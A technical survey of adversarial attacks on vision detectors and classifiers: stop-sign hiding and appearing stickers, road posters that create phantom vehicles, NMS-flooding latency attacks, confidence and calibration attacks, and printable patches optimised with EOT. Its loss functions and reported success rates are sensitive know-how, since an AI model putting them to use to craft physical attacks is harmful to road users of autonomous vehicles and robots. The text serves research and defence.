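An appearing attack begins with candidates that the detector scores close to zero. For example, an early YOLO model might give a box on a blank wall an objectness of 0.01 and a class score of 0.30 for stop sign, so its confidence score is 0.003. An attacker could lift this past 0.5 by raising the class score to 0.95 and the objectness to just over 0.526, which requires increasing the class logit by 3.8 and the objectness logit by 4.7. Hiding the pedestrian at the same threshold required lowering the objectness logit by only 2.1.

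The gradient of a low score is also small. The confidence score s itself is a factor in the gradient, so a change in the objectness logit affects the score of this box about 30 times less than it affects the pedestrian's score. If an attacker adds up the scores of many boxes or images, those that already score high will dominate the sum. Minimising −log s avoids this, because the factor cancels out:

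∇(−log s) = −[(1 − o) · ∇z_o + (1 − c) · ∇z_c].

Many detectors have training losses that contain logarithms of this kind. An attacker can therefore add a false object to an image's labels and change the pixels until the training loss falls, as Liu and colleagues did with DPatch.

*TOG* (2020) presents hiding, relabelling and appearing attacks as variants of one method, which it applies to YOLO and SSD, another one-stage detector. The attacker specifies the detections the altered image should produce and chooses a loss to match. For a relabelling attack, as *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) explains, the list of specified detections keeps the correct boxes but replaces the true class with the chosen one. For an appearing attack, the list contains false objects. *TOG* also describes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on any image. The attacker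 computes it once in advance, so applying it adds almost no delay. The experiments used digital images from PASCAL VOC and COCO.

An appearing attack has to raise the logits a lot, but it succeeds as soon as one box in a suitable place passes the threshold, whereas a hiding attack fails if even one box over the object stays above it. NMS deletes the false box only if a higher-scoring box of the same class overlaps it, and then that box gives the attacker a false object. The attacker can also design a whole poster, because no real sign has to stay recognisable. Against a robot without a tracker, a false object in a single frame can be enough.

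### Stickers and posters that hide or imitate a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, tried both kinds of attack on YOLOv2. To hide a stop sign, they minimised the highest stop sign probability over all boxes and covered the sign with a full poster or two rectangular stickers. They filmed it from 9 metres away until it left the picture. Indoors, the detector missed the sign in 85.6 per cent of the frames with the poster and 85.0 per cent with the stickers. Outdoors, the rates were 72.5 and 63.5 per cent. The stickers were especially ineffective when they had begun to leave the picture and part of the sign was still visible.

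Faster R-CNN, run on the outdoor videos, missed the sign in 40.2 per cent of the frames with the poster and 18.9 per cent of those with the stickers. Its threshold was 0.8, and the rates would probably be lower at 0.5. The published rates also include any frames in which the detector would have missed a clean sign.

Eykholt and colleagues optimised a sticker for the appearing attack by first raising the objectness of a box to 0.2 and then raising only its class score for stop sign. Once the class score passed 0.5, the product of the two scores exceeded 0.1, the threshold they had set for YOLOv2. They put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 3 metres. YOLOv2 detected stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of the frames, depending on the video.

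The low threshold of 0.1 made this attack easier, because a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would discard a box that scored just above 0.1. It also made hiding a sign harder. Eykholt and colleagues call their results for making objects appear preliminary, because they spent much less time on them and simulated fewer changes in viewing conditions. The lower and more variable success rates therefore do not show that inventing a sign is harder than hiding one.

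Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) developed both attacks more fully in *Seeing isn't Believing*, mainly on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. Their hiding attack uses stickers that cover 20 to 25 per cent of a real stop sign's surface. The stickers are optimised to lower the objectness and class scores and to make the network's features for the altered sign differ from those for a clean one. In tests at 5 to 25 metres, adding the feature term raised the success rate on YOLOv3 from 53 to 60 per cent of frames. Placing the sign in realistic street scenes during optimisation raised it more, from 31 to 53 per cent.

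For the appearing attack, they printed a poster of 60 by 60 centimetres. At each iteration they worked out which cell of the detector's grid contained the centre of the poster, and minimised

L = 1 − o + β · Σ_j (p_j − y_j)²,

where o is the objectness in that cell, p_j is the predicted probability of class j, and y_j is 1 for stop sign and 0 for every other class. They always used the finest of YOLOv3's three grids, since it detects small objects from few pixels and they considered it the easiest to deceive. A nearby poster is too large for this grid to see as one small object. They therefore gave it a nested design, in which the whole poster acts at long range and its central part acts at short range.

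The hiding attack worked better at long range, and the appearing attack worked better at short range. Hiding succeeded in an average of 89 per cent of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but in 70 per cent at 10 to 15 metres. Appearing succeeded in over 98 per cent at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day and became less reliable further away, especially at wide angles or in sunlight. A closer camera captures more of the real sign's features, which makes the sign harder to hide, and more of the poster's features, which makes the false sign easier to detect. A car may therefore detect a hidden sign when it has little room left to brake, and may detect a false sign only at short range.

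Zhao and colleagues also filmed the signs from a moving car. At 30 km/h on a straight road, the hiding attack succeeded in 72 per cent of the frames and the appearing attack in 76 per cent. When the car turned left at a crossroads, the rates were 60 and 78 per cent. They analysed the videos afterwards, and the detector did not control the car.

In outdoor transfer attacks from YOLOv3 to Mask R-CNN, a detector related to Faster R-CNN, the hiding attack succeeded in only 9 per cent of the frames, but the appearing attack succeeded in 56 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, so it still detects altered ones but also detects imitations. A lower threshold produces the same trade-off. The appearing attack was less successful on SSD, where it worked in only 8 per cent of the outdoor frames.

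### False vehicles in three dimensions

A false vehicle ahead requires a car to brake or change lanes, whereas a false stop sign on a wall may lie outside its path. Cars need an obstacle's position in metres, so many use 3D detectors, which return a box with a position, size and direction in space. Some 3D detectors use only camera images and must infer distance from visual cues, so a flat picture on the road can appear in their output as a solid object. Researchers have also created false obstacles with projectors or with laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR sensor.

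Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, developed AdvRoad, a method for generating posters that resemble ordinary road surface. They used a drone to collect over 2,000 images of vehicle-sized patches of road and trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into posters. One part of the generator's loss is lower when a second network cannot distinguish the poster from real road. The other part is the 3D detector's training loss, computed with a false vehicle added to the labels at the poster's position. They then kept the generator fixed and adjusted the random numbers to find the most effective poster for a given scene.

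Six camera-based detectors were tested on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, with digital posters of 2 by 4 metres placed 7 to 10 metres from the car. Each detector was attacked 2,000 times. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported a vehicle with a score above 0.1 and a centre within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The success rate ranged from 37 to 63 per cent, compared with at most 1.5 per cent without a poster. When the centres had to lie within 0.5 metres of each other, the rate fell to between 8 and 29 per cent.

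Wang, He and colleagues achieved the highest success rate, 62.6 per cent, with posters tuned to each test image. Random posters from the same generator succeeded in 23.4 per cent of attempts on the same detector. An attacker who prints a poster in advance cannot tune it to every passing car and every frame, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to how often such an attack would work. The threshold of 0.1 also makes it easier for an attack to succeed.

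A plain photograph of a vehicle, placed on the road surface, fooled the detectors in 6 to 45 per cent of attempts. For one detector, its success rate was within 4 percentage points of AdvRoad's. Camera-based 3D detection can therefore be fooled without any optimisation, although a driver would notice a picture of a car far more easily than an AdvRoad poster. An earlier poster by the same group, designed with no limit on its appearance, succeeded in 83 to 93 per cent of attempts. After the researchers fine-tuned the detectors on images containing the posters, the earlier poster's success rate fell below 2 per cent, while AdvRoad still succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. They attribute this difference to AdvRoad's variety and its resemblance to real road.

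Wang, He and colleagues also printed a poster on banner fabric and tested it with a detector they had trained for their own camera. The poster produced a false vehicle in 49 per cent of cases in sunlight, 28 per cent in shade and 20 per cent indoors. Wrinkling or partly covering the poster mostly shifted the false vehicle without removing it. Lighting and printing errors mattered more, because the pattern depends on slight differences in colour.

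Transfer attacks were much weaker. Wang, He and colleagues generated 500 posters for one detector, picked the ten that gave the highest scores, and tried them on the other detectors. The success rate was as low as 2.4 per cent between models that convert the camera image into a 3D view in different ways. It reached 25.5 per cent for one pair that shared a backbone and used a similar conversion. An attacker who does not know which detector a car uses would thus be much less likely to succeed than the main results imply.

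### Flooding the detector with false boxes

An attacker can raise the scores of thousands of candidates at once instead of placing one false object. NMS would normally remove most of them, because neighbouring boxes overlap. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) prevented this by shrinking the boxes. Two boxes of 100 by 200 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 deletes the lower-scoring one. If both shrink around their centres to 50 by 100 pixels, their IoU drops to 0.43 and NMS keeps both. At 15 by 30 pixels, they no longer overlap.

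Daedalus raised the share of false detections in the output to 99.9 per cent and lowered mAP to 0. Wang, Li and colleagues also optimised adversarial examples on several detectors at once, to attack models whose parameters they did not know, and demonstrated the attack with printed posters. A robot that receives such output has no usable list of objects, but the failure is easy to notice.

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) describes a universal perturbation designed to slow the detector by adding phantom boxes that overload non-maximum suppression (NMS). It preserves the detections of real objects, so the attack can remain unnoticed for longer. The extra boxes add work because NMS compares boxes in pairs. 101 candidates form 5,050 possible pairs, and 19,000 form about 180 million.

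Delays grow far less than the number of pairs of candidate detections, because graphics processors make many comparisons at once and the network's own computing time stays the same. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects the published measurements. An attack called Groundswell raised the number of candidates on a small YOLOv5 model from 101 to about 19,000, and the total time per image rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector then found only 18 per cent of the objects it had originally detected. A less noticeable version of the attack preserved 64 per cent and took 24.0 milliseconds. Another attack, Overload, reportedly increased the time for a single image up to tenfold on a small device, and attacks with projectors have produced delays of several seconds.

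EVADE, an independent evaluation that Gu and colleagues discuss, casts doubt on the practical danger of these attacks. It tested four attacks, including Daedalus and Phantom Sponges, on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, and the universal patterns failed on images from a different dataset. Newer models also pass fewer candidates to NMS, at most 8,000 in YOLOv8 compared with 25,000 in YOLOv5. EVADE concludes that such attacks cannot push NMS on a graphics processor past a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, the delay could reach 2 seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed under half a second with YOLOv8. EVADE estimated these limits from timing tests with artificial numbers of boxes and did not time each attack on each device.

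False boxes that survive NMS also slow the tracker, which typically compares every known object with every new detection. False objects can accumulate in the tracker's memory. If it keeps them for 30 frames and receives 300 false detections per frame, it could hold up to 9,000. In one test on an embedded computer, SlowTrack, an attack designed for this weakness, raised the average number of tracked objects from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time per frame from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. Tracking therefore took about 43 times as long, compared with an average of 454 times in the original SlowTrack experiments, so the delay depends heavily on the hardware and software. The attack also ruined the tracking accuracy, which makes it easier to notice than Phantom Sponges.

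False objects can still slow a system whose detector does not use NMS. TrackFlood, a recent attack described by Gu and colleagues, optimises the scores of the output slots in YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR so that many false objects reach the tracker. The detectors' own computing time stayed within 1 per cent of normal, because they process a fixed number of slots. With a universal perturbation of at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, the total time for detection and tracking rose by 9 to 47 per cent in tests with a common tracker, and no frame missed its deadline of 33 milliseconds. At 32 steps, a much more visible change, the total time rose by a factor of up to 13.5 with a different tracker, and every frame missed the deadline.

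RT-DETR's 300 query slots did not reliably protect it from the flood. It resisted in scenes with few objects, but in crowded scenes it overloaded the tracker more than the other detectors did. These tests used digital perturbations, so they do not show whether a printed pattern could cause the same delay.

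## Attacks that change the confidence and leave the label alone

A perturbation can also leave every label correct and change only the scores. This matters when a machine uses the score in a later decision. If the planner never receives the score, the change has no effect as long as the object stays above the threshold. For example, a delivery robot might drive at full speed when it scores a crossing sign above 0.9, slow down when the score is lower, and call a remote operator when the score is below 0.6. An attacker who lowers the scores can make the robot drive slowly past signs it reads correctly and keep the operator busy with needless calls. If the robot has misread a sign, an attacker who raises the score can stop it from calling the operator.

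Weighting sensors by confidence creates a similar weakness. If a camera places a pedestrian at 10 metres and a LiDAR at 12, both with a confidence of 0.9, the weighted average is 11 metres. If an attack lowers the camera's confidence to 0.3, the average moves to 11.5 metres, although both sensors still report a pedestrian at the same distances.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure such attacks by the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between a model's scores and how often it is right. They sort the predictions into bins by score and compute

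ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|,

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, N is the total number, acc_m is the share of correct predictions in the bin, and conf_m is the average score there.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 traffic signs. It gives 60 of them an average score of 0.95 and gets 57 right, so confidence matches accuracy. It gives the other 40 an average score of 0.75 and gets 32 right, an accuracy of 0.80. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. An attacker then lowers the average score of the first 60 signs to 0.55 without changing any labels. Overall accuracy stays at 89 per cent, but the ECE rises to 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26.

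ECE measures calibration across a whole set of predictions, so an attack on one object may barely change it. If the attacker lowers the confidence of only one correctly labelled sign from 0.95 to 0.55, the ECE in this example rises by about 0.005, even though the robot may be approaching that sign.

### Four attacks on the confidence of a classifier

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, were the first to attack uncertainty estimates in this way. Their target was a classifier that may decline to answer when its confidence is low. As Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, describe it, the attack minimises

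γ · p_k(x + δ), subject to k remaining the top class.

Here p_k is the score of the predicted class k, and γ is 1 if the prediction is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The attack tends to make the classifier reject correct predictions and accept wrong ones. The attacker has to know the true labels to choose γ.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied four attacks, all of which must keep the predicted label:

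- The underconfidence attack minimises p_k − max_{j≠k} p_j, the lead of the top class over the runner-up.
- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − p_k.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones, by the same rule as Galil and El-Yaniv.
- The random confidence attack draws a target score for each image and moves the confidence up or down towards it. The resulting scores look plausible but carry little information.

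The black-box version needs only the model's output scores. It changes small squares at random positions and keeps a change if the loss falls and the label stays the same. Obadinma and colleagues allowed each pixel value to move by 5 per cent of its range, about 13 brightness steps out of 255, and ran up to 1,000 iterations per image. The white-box version uses projected gradient descent. Full steps often changed the label, so the researchers applied only part of each step.

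One of their three datasets was the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes of sign. They attacked 500 test images on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and on a Vision Transformer (ViT). Without an attack, ResNet-50 labelled 97.2 per cent of the signs correctly and the ViT labelled 94.7 per cent correctly.

| Black-box attack on traffic signs | ResNet: ECE | ResNet: average confidence | ViT: ECE | ViT: average confidence |
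|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.980 | 0.040 | 0.922 |
| Underconfidence | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.459 | 0.498 |
| Overconfidence | 0.029 | 0.998 | 0.029 | 0.976 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.419 | 0.597 | 0.519 | 0.509 |
| Random confidence | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0.454 | 0.538 |

The ECE values in this table understate the danger of the overconfidence attack, which even improved the ECE of the ViT, a model that had been slightly underconfident. If every ResNet score rose to 1, the ECE would be only 1 − 0.972 = 0.028, because the model is right about nearly every sign. The danger comes from the roughly 14 signs out of 500 that it misreads. Obadinma and colleagues name a car failing to brake for a stop sign as a possible consequence, but they did not test this.

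Lowering the confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For signs that the ResNet scored at about 0.90, a drop of 10 percentage points took 12 queries on average, and an equally large rise took 99. Part of this difference comes from the shape of the score function. Moving the score from 0.90 to 0.80 lowers the log-odds of the top class by 0.8, whereas moving it to 0.99 raises them by 2.4.

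### How large the error can become

Obadinma and colleagues prove that maximum miscalibration can raise the ECE to at most 1 − q/K for a classifier with accuracy q and K classes. The worst case gives every wrong prediction a confidence of 1. These predictions make up a share of 1 − q, and their gap is 1. Every correct prediction gets the lowest confidence that a top class can have, which is 1/K, when all classes tie. Their share is q and their gap is 1 − 1/K. The total is

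q · (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − q/K.

With an accuracy of 0.97 and 43 classes, the bound is 1 − 0.97/43, or about 0.98. It depends little on accuracy when there are many classes. At an accuracy of 0.50, it would be about 0.99.

The measured values of 0.419 and 0.519 are far below the bound. Obadinma and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of iterations, but their objective probably contributes too. The underconfidence attack stops when the top two classes have almost equal confidence scores, which can happen with both at nearly 0.5. To reach the bound, the attacker would have to bring all 43 classes to about 0.023 while keeping the correct one slightly ahead.

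### Attacking an unknown model and avoiding detection

Obadinma and colleagues tested transfer only on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Underconfidence perturbations made for the ViT lowered a ResNet's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.780 with the black-box method and to 0.729 with the white-box method. A direct black-box attack on the ResNet lowered its confidence to 0.465.

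An attack designed to preserve one model's labels may still change another's. When Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of the ViT and the ResNet, the white-box perturbations lowered the average confidence from 0.920 to 0.637, yet the ECE was only 0.048. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so the accuracy must have dropped below 0.69. The attack therefore changed many of the combined model's labels.

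Some tools for detecting adversarial images also work less well against these attacks. SpectralDefense, which looks for traces of an attack in an image's frequencies, had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 99.1 per cent when separating clean traffic signs from those altered by the ordinary black-box attack. AUROC is the probability that the tool ranks a random altered image above a random clean one. It fell to 83.0 per cent for the black-box underconfidence attack and 50.4 per cent, no better than chance, for the black-box overconfidence attack. The white-box versions of these two attacks were much easier to detect on the same signs, with AUROCs of 94.8 and 99.0 per cent.

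### What adversarial training recovers

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed images, limits these attacks but often lowers confidence on ordinary images. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) compared models trained with and without it. They tried four attacks that raise or lower the confidence in either the true or the predicted label, and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) using bins with equal numbers of images.

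| Calibration error, in per cent | No attack | Strongest of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard training | 3.70 | 47.23 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 9.03 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 3.06 | 18.79 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 20.69 | 25.59 |

The attack budget was 2 brightness steps on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training had a large benefit on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained model was worse calibrated without an attack than the standard model was under the strongest attack.

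Ledda and colleagues explain this loss of confidence with a simplified model of two classes. If the true probability of one class is z and an attacker can shift the score by β, the best adversarially trained classifier outputs

α = z − β · (2z − 1).

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the score is 0.82. The derivation assumes that training reaches an equilibrium between attacker and model, which real training may not do, but the predicted underconfidence appeared in nearly all of the 23 adversarially trained classifiers tested. In the signed version of the ECE used for these tests, positive values mean underconfidence. One CIFAR-10 model with an accuracy of 86 per cent had a signed error of 0.39 before any attack, so its average score must have been roughly 0.47. A robot that asks for help when the score is below 0.5 could hardly use such a model without a new threshold.

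The signed error rose by 0.05 to 0.18 when Ledda and colleagues attacked the models to lower their confidence, and fell by 0.07 to 0.27 when they attacked to raise it. These ranges omit one model whose unreliable gradients may make it look more robust than it is.

A robot might also use low confidence to recognise objects it never learned. Ledda and colleagues tested six of the models on images from ten unfamiliar classes, measuring uncertainty by the spread of the scores over the classes. Before the attack, the AUROC for telling unfamiliar from familiar images was 0.82 to 0.84. After an overconfidence attack on the unfamiliar images, it fell to 0.64 to 0.68 for five models and 0.35 for the sixth. That sixth model was usually more certain about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones.

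### Defences made for calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues compared several defences against maximum miscalibration on the traffic signs. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides all logits by one constant, left the ResNet's ECE at 0.396, close to the 0.419 measured without a defence. Ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 0.160. Their own variant, which trains on underconfident and overconfident examples, lowered it less, to 0.324.

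Compression scaling, the second proposal, lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.097. It maps low scores into a narrow range of higher ones, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right. This can lower the ECE while making the scores less useful to a robot. If a classifier were 97 per cent accurate and gave every sign a score of 0.97, its ECE would be almost zero, but the robot could not use the scores to identify the misread signs. Compression scaling has a milder form of this problem, because it also raises the low scores that should prompt a call for help.

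The best result on the signs, 0.071, came from an existing defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers, which alters the returned scores to mislead attackers who rely on queries. An attacker with the full model could probably bypass it by computing gradients from the unaltered logits.

### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues also tried to bound the effect of an attack in advance using randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and combines the results. For a perturbation of limited size, this guarantees (with high statistical confidence) that the label stays the same and the score stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

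One of Emde and colleagues' certificates bounds the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct prediction or 0 for a wrong one. The bound follows directly from the worst case, in which every correct prediction gets the score l and every wrong one gets u. The ECE is harder to bound because a small change can move a prediction into another bin, so they used a numerical solver to search for the worst combination of scores and bins. The solver may miss the true maximum, so its result is an estimate of the worst case, not a strict guarantee.

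They then fine-tuned adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on perturbations that maximise the calibration error. Perturbation sizes are Euclidean distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At a size of 0.2, the estimated worst-case expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed, from 27.8 to 27.2 per cent. At 1.0, it fell from 56.4 to 47.1 per cent, but the models compared at that size had a certified accuracy of only 35 to 38 per cent. The gains on ImageNet were very small.

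A perturbation with a distance of 1.0 changes each value by about 5 brightness steps if it is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. Changing a single pixel from black to white already gives a distance of 1.7, so these certificates do not cover a visible patch. The evaluation also used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, far too many for a robot that has to react to every frame.

### What changes with an object detector

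All the experiments above used image classifiers and digital perturbations of the whole image. With a detector, lowering an object's confidence can also remove it from the output. At a threshold of 0.5, a correct detection at 0.55 disappears once its logit falls by just over 0.2, while the pedestrian at 0.86 disappears only after a fall of about 1.8. A weak underconfidence attack can therefore hide a distant or partly covered object, and the robot can't ask for help with an object it no longer detects.

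To change only the confidence, an attacker would have to keep every true detection above the threshold t and every discarded candidate below it. This limits the calibration error. If a share p of the reported detections is correct, the error is largest when the correct detections have confidence just above t and the false ones have confidence 1. By the reasoning of Obadinma and colleagues, the error is then at most 1 − p · t, or about 0.52 for p = 0.97 and t = 0.5.

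The structure of the detector affects how easily an attacker can change the confidence without changing the label. In an early YOLO model, an attacker can lower the objectness score alone, which leaves the box's top class unchanged. But NMS may then keep a neighbouring box that fits less well, which would shift the object's estimated position.

The damage is also harder to measure in a detector. The detection expected calibration error (ECE) of Pathiraja and colleagues compares precision with the confidence score, in bins that also depend on the properties of the boxes. It includes only reported detections. If an attack pushes a pedestrian's score below the threshold, that detection is no longer counted, and the error can even fall if the detection had been underconfident. A test on a detector therefore has to count lost and added objects separately from the calibration error of the remaining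 detections.

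## How printed patterns keep their effect in front of a real camera

An attacker who prints a pattern no longer controls the pixels that the detector receives. The printer and the lighting change the colours, and the camera shrinks, blurs and compresses the result. Suppose a digital patch lowers the pedestrian's objectness logit by 3.0, from 2.2 to −0.8, so that the confidence score falls from 0.86 to 0.29. If printing and photography remove 40 per cent of the effect, the logit falls only to 0.4 and the score to 0.57. At a threshold of 0.5 the car still detects the pedestrian, so losing part of the effect is enough to make the attack fail.

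### What happens between the file and the detector

Printer inks can reproduce only some of the colours that an image file can store. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours and scanned it. The median difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just visible, and the printed colours were 46 per cent less saturated on average. Glossy paper adds further errors because it reflects lamps and sky, which reduces the printed pattern's contrast.

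Lighting can weaken a printed patch more than digital tests suggest. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested a printed patch on YOLOv3 in a room with an adjustable lamp. The patch, made by Lee and Kolter's method, is meant to suppress detection of objects it does not touch. With the camera's exposure time fixed, strong light turned pixels pure white, and the detector performed as well as it did without the patch. The same patch, pasted in digitally, worked at every brightness. The printed patch also failed under blue to magenta light.

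To check whether software could imitate the coloured light, Schack and colleagues trained a small network to match digital images to the photographs as closely as possible. In one comparison, the detector reached an mAP of 0.40 with the patch under the real lamp and 0.14 with the digital imitation, which is the "up to 64 per cent" discrepancy they report. This figure comes from one colour of light on one indoor scene with six objects, so it is closer to a worst case than to a typical discrepancy.

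A printed pattern loses detail with distance because it covers fewer pixels in the image. An object of width L at distance d is f · L/d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a camera with an image 1,280 pixels wide and a field of view of 84 degrees, f is about 711, so a pattern 40 centimetres wide covers 57 pixels at 5 metres and 14 at 20 metres. If the software shrinks the image to 416 pixels wide for the detector, those widths fall to 18 and 5 pixels. Viewing the pattern at 60 degrees from straight ahead halves its apparent width.

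Schack and colleagues found that their patch still worked when they tilted it up to 40 degrees away from the camera. It lost its effect when they rotated it more than 20 degrees in its own plane, even though the training had included random rotations.

Motion and optics also blur the printed pattern. A pattern that crosses the view at 5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which smears any finer detail along the direction of travel. A slightly out-of-focus lens blurs detail in every direction. The camera then adjusts the white balance, reduces noise and compresses the image, and compression discards the fine colour variations that many digital perturbations depend on.

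Even when a scene is still, each photograph of it is different. For *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), Biton, Shams and colleagues photographed unchanged laboratory scenes every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78 per cent of the pixels differed between consecutive photographs.

### Optimising for many views at once

The standard remedy is to include these changes in the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this expectation over transformation (EOT). For a printed patch p, attackers usually combine it with two penalties:

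p* = arg min_p E_{x,t}[L_adv(A(x, p, t))] + α · L_print(p) + β · TV(p).

The function A applies a random transformation t to the patch, which sets its size, angle, position, brightness, contrast and noise, and then pastes it into a photograph x. The loss L_adv is the same as in a digital attack. E is the average over all photographs and transformations, and α and β weight the penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

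Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the attacker estimates it. In each iteration the attacker draws n photographs and n random transformations, pastes in the patch, runs the detector and averages the gradients:

g = (1/n) · Σ_i ∇_p L_adv(A(x_i, p, t_i)).

The attacker then changes the patch by a small step against g and draws new samples. Details that help only at one size and angle push the gradient in different directions from sample to sample and largely cancel out, while details that help in most samples add up. The method requires transformations that gradients can pass through, which is easy for scaling, rotation and brightness but harder for a camera's compression.

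Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on an image classifier. They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimised to be classified as a rifle, and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in 2. A baseball made to be classified as "espresso" received that label in 59 per cent of its photographs. These results show that a physical pattern can work from many angles, at least against a classifier.

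Athalye and colleagues found that making a pattern work under a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. A patch can already use any colour, so making it work across more views weakens its effect in each one instead. Shrestha and colleagues measured this on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, using simulated aerial images of vehicles. Patches fitted to one image each hid the vehicle in all 24 test images and removed 47 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single patch optimised over 855 images hid 58 per cent of the vehicles and removed only 6.5 per cent of the vehicle pixels outside it. A published picture of a patch disrupting a whole scene may therefore show a patch that works only on that picture.

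### Penalties for unprintable colours and fine detail

A printability penalty measures how far each pixel of the patch is from the nearest colour that the printer can produce. One of the versions that Shrestha and colleagues use is

L_print = (1/N) · Σ_u max(0, min_k D(p_u, c_k) − τ) / τ,

where p_u is the colour of pixel u, N is the number of pixels, c_k are the printable colours, D is the perceived difference between two colours and τ is a tolerance. A pixel within the tolerance costs nothing. The non-printability score, an older penalty that many attacks use, takes a fixed reference palette for c_k, whereas Shrestha and colleagues took the colours from their scanned chart. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, describes another approach. It trains a small network on a printed and photographed colour board to predict how each colour will look to the camera, and applies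 that prediction to the patch during optimisation.

The smoothness penalty is the total variation,

TV(p) = Σ_{i,j} √[(p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})²],

which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A square of 100 by 100 pixels that alternates between black and white at every pixel has a total variation of about 14,000. A square that is black on one half and white on the other has one of 100. From a distance the camera would average the fine chequerboard to a uniform grey, while the two halves would remain visible.

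Shrestha and colleagues also measured how much a set of such constraints weakens the attack. On the same 24 images, the success rate fell from 58 per cent for the patch with free pixels to 42 per cent for a printable one. The printable patch had a limited palette and smoother areas, it resembled an ordinary cargo design, and its training simulated printing errors. The 16-point drop is the combined effect of all four.

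The colour limit alone can even help the attacker. When Shrestha and colleagues replaced a generic palette with the measured printer palette and kept all other settings equal, the attack became stronger on three of six segmentation models with fixed classes and weaker on two of four object detectors. The number of colours, from 3 to 32, had no consistent effect. Three palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation, but different hues, gave success rates from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent. Which colours are used seems to matter more than how many, though Shrestha and colleagues tested this on only one model and could not explain it. None of the patches had much effect on the four detectors, where the success rate was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than with an unoptimised decal of the same size.

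A smoothness penalty need not weaken the attack either. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed the smoothness term from their attack, AdvAD, in a digital test. The attack became weaker on Faster R-CNN, whose mAP rose from 29.3 to 37.8 per cent, and slightly weaker on YOLOv5, but barely changed on SSD. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) describes a possible reason. Pasting the patch into an image shrinks it, so some of its pixels hardly ever influence the image and receive almost no gradient. A small smoothness penalty ties these pixels to their neighbours, which lets the optimiser use the whole patch. A heavy penalty would still remove detail that the attack needs.

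### What printing costs in practice

Wu, Lim and colleagues optimised patches on 10,000 photographs of people and printed the patches as posters. Their loss squares the amount by which each box's logit exceeds −1 and ignores boxes with lower logits, which leaves some margin below a cut-off of zero. They then took 630 photographs at 15 locations, with people holding the posters at two heights and two distances from the camera.

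The optimised posters lowered the detectors' average precision more than plain or unoptimised ones did. The best patch worked much less well when people held it upside down, so the pattern itself mattered, not just the area it covered. All the patches were less effective on posters than in digital tests. A patch trained with no random transformations except resizing was less effective than the standard one when measured by average precision. The difference was smaller when Wu, Lim and colleagues counted the people the detector missed, which suggests that training with random transformations (EOT) helped less in this test than its reputation implies.

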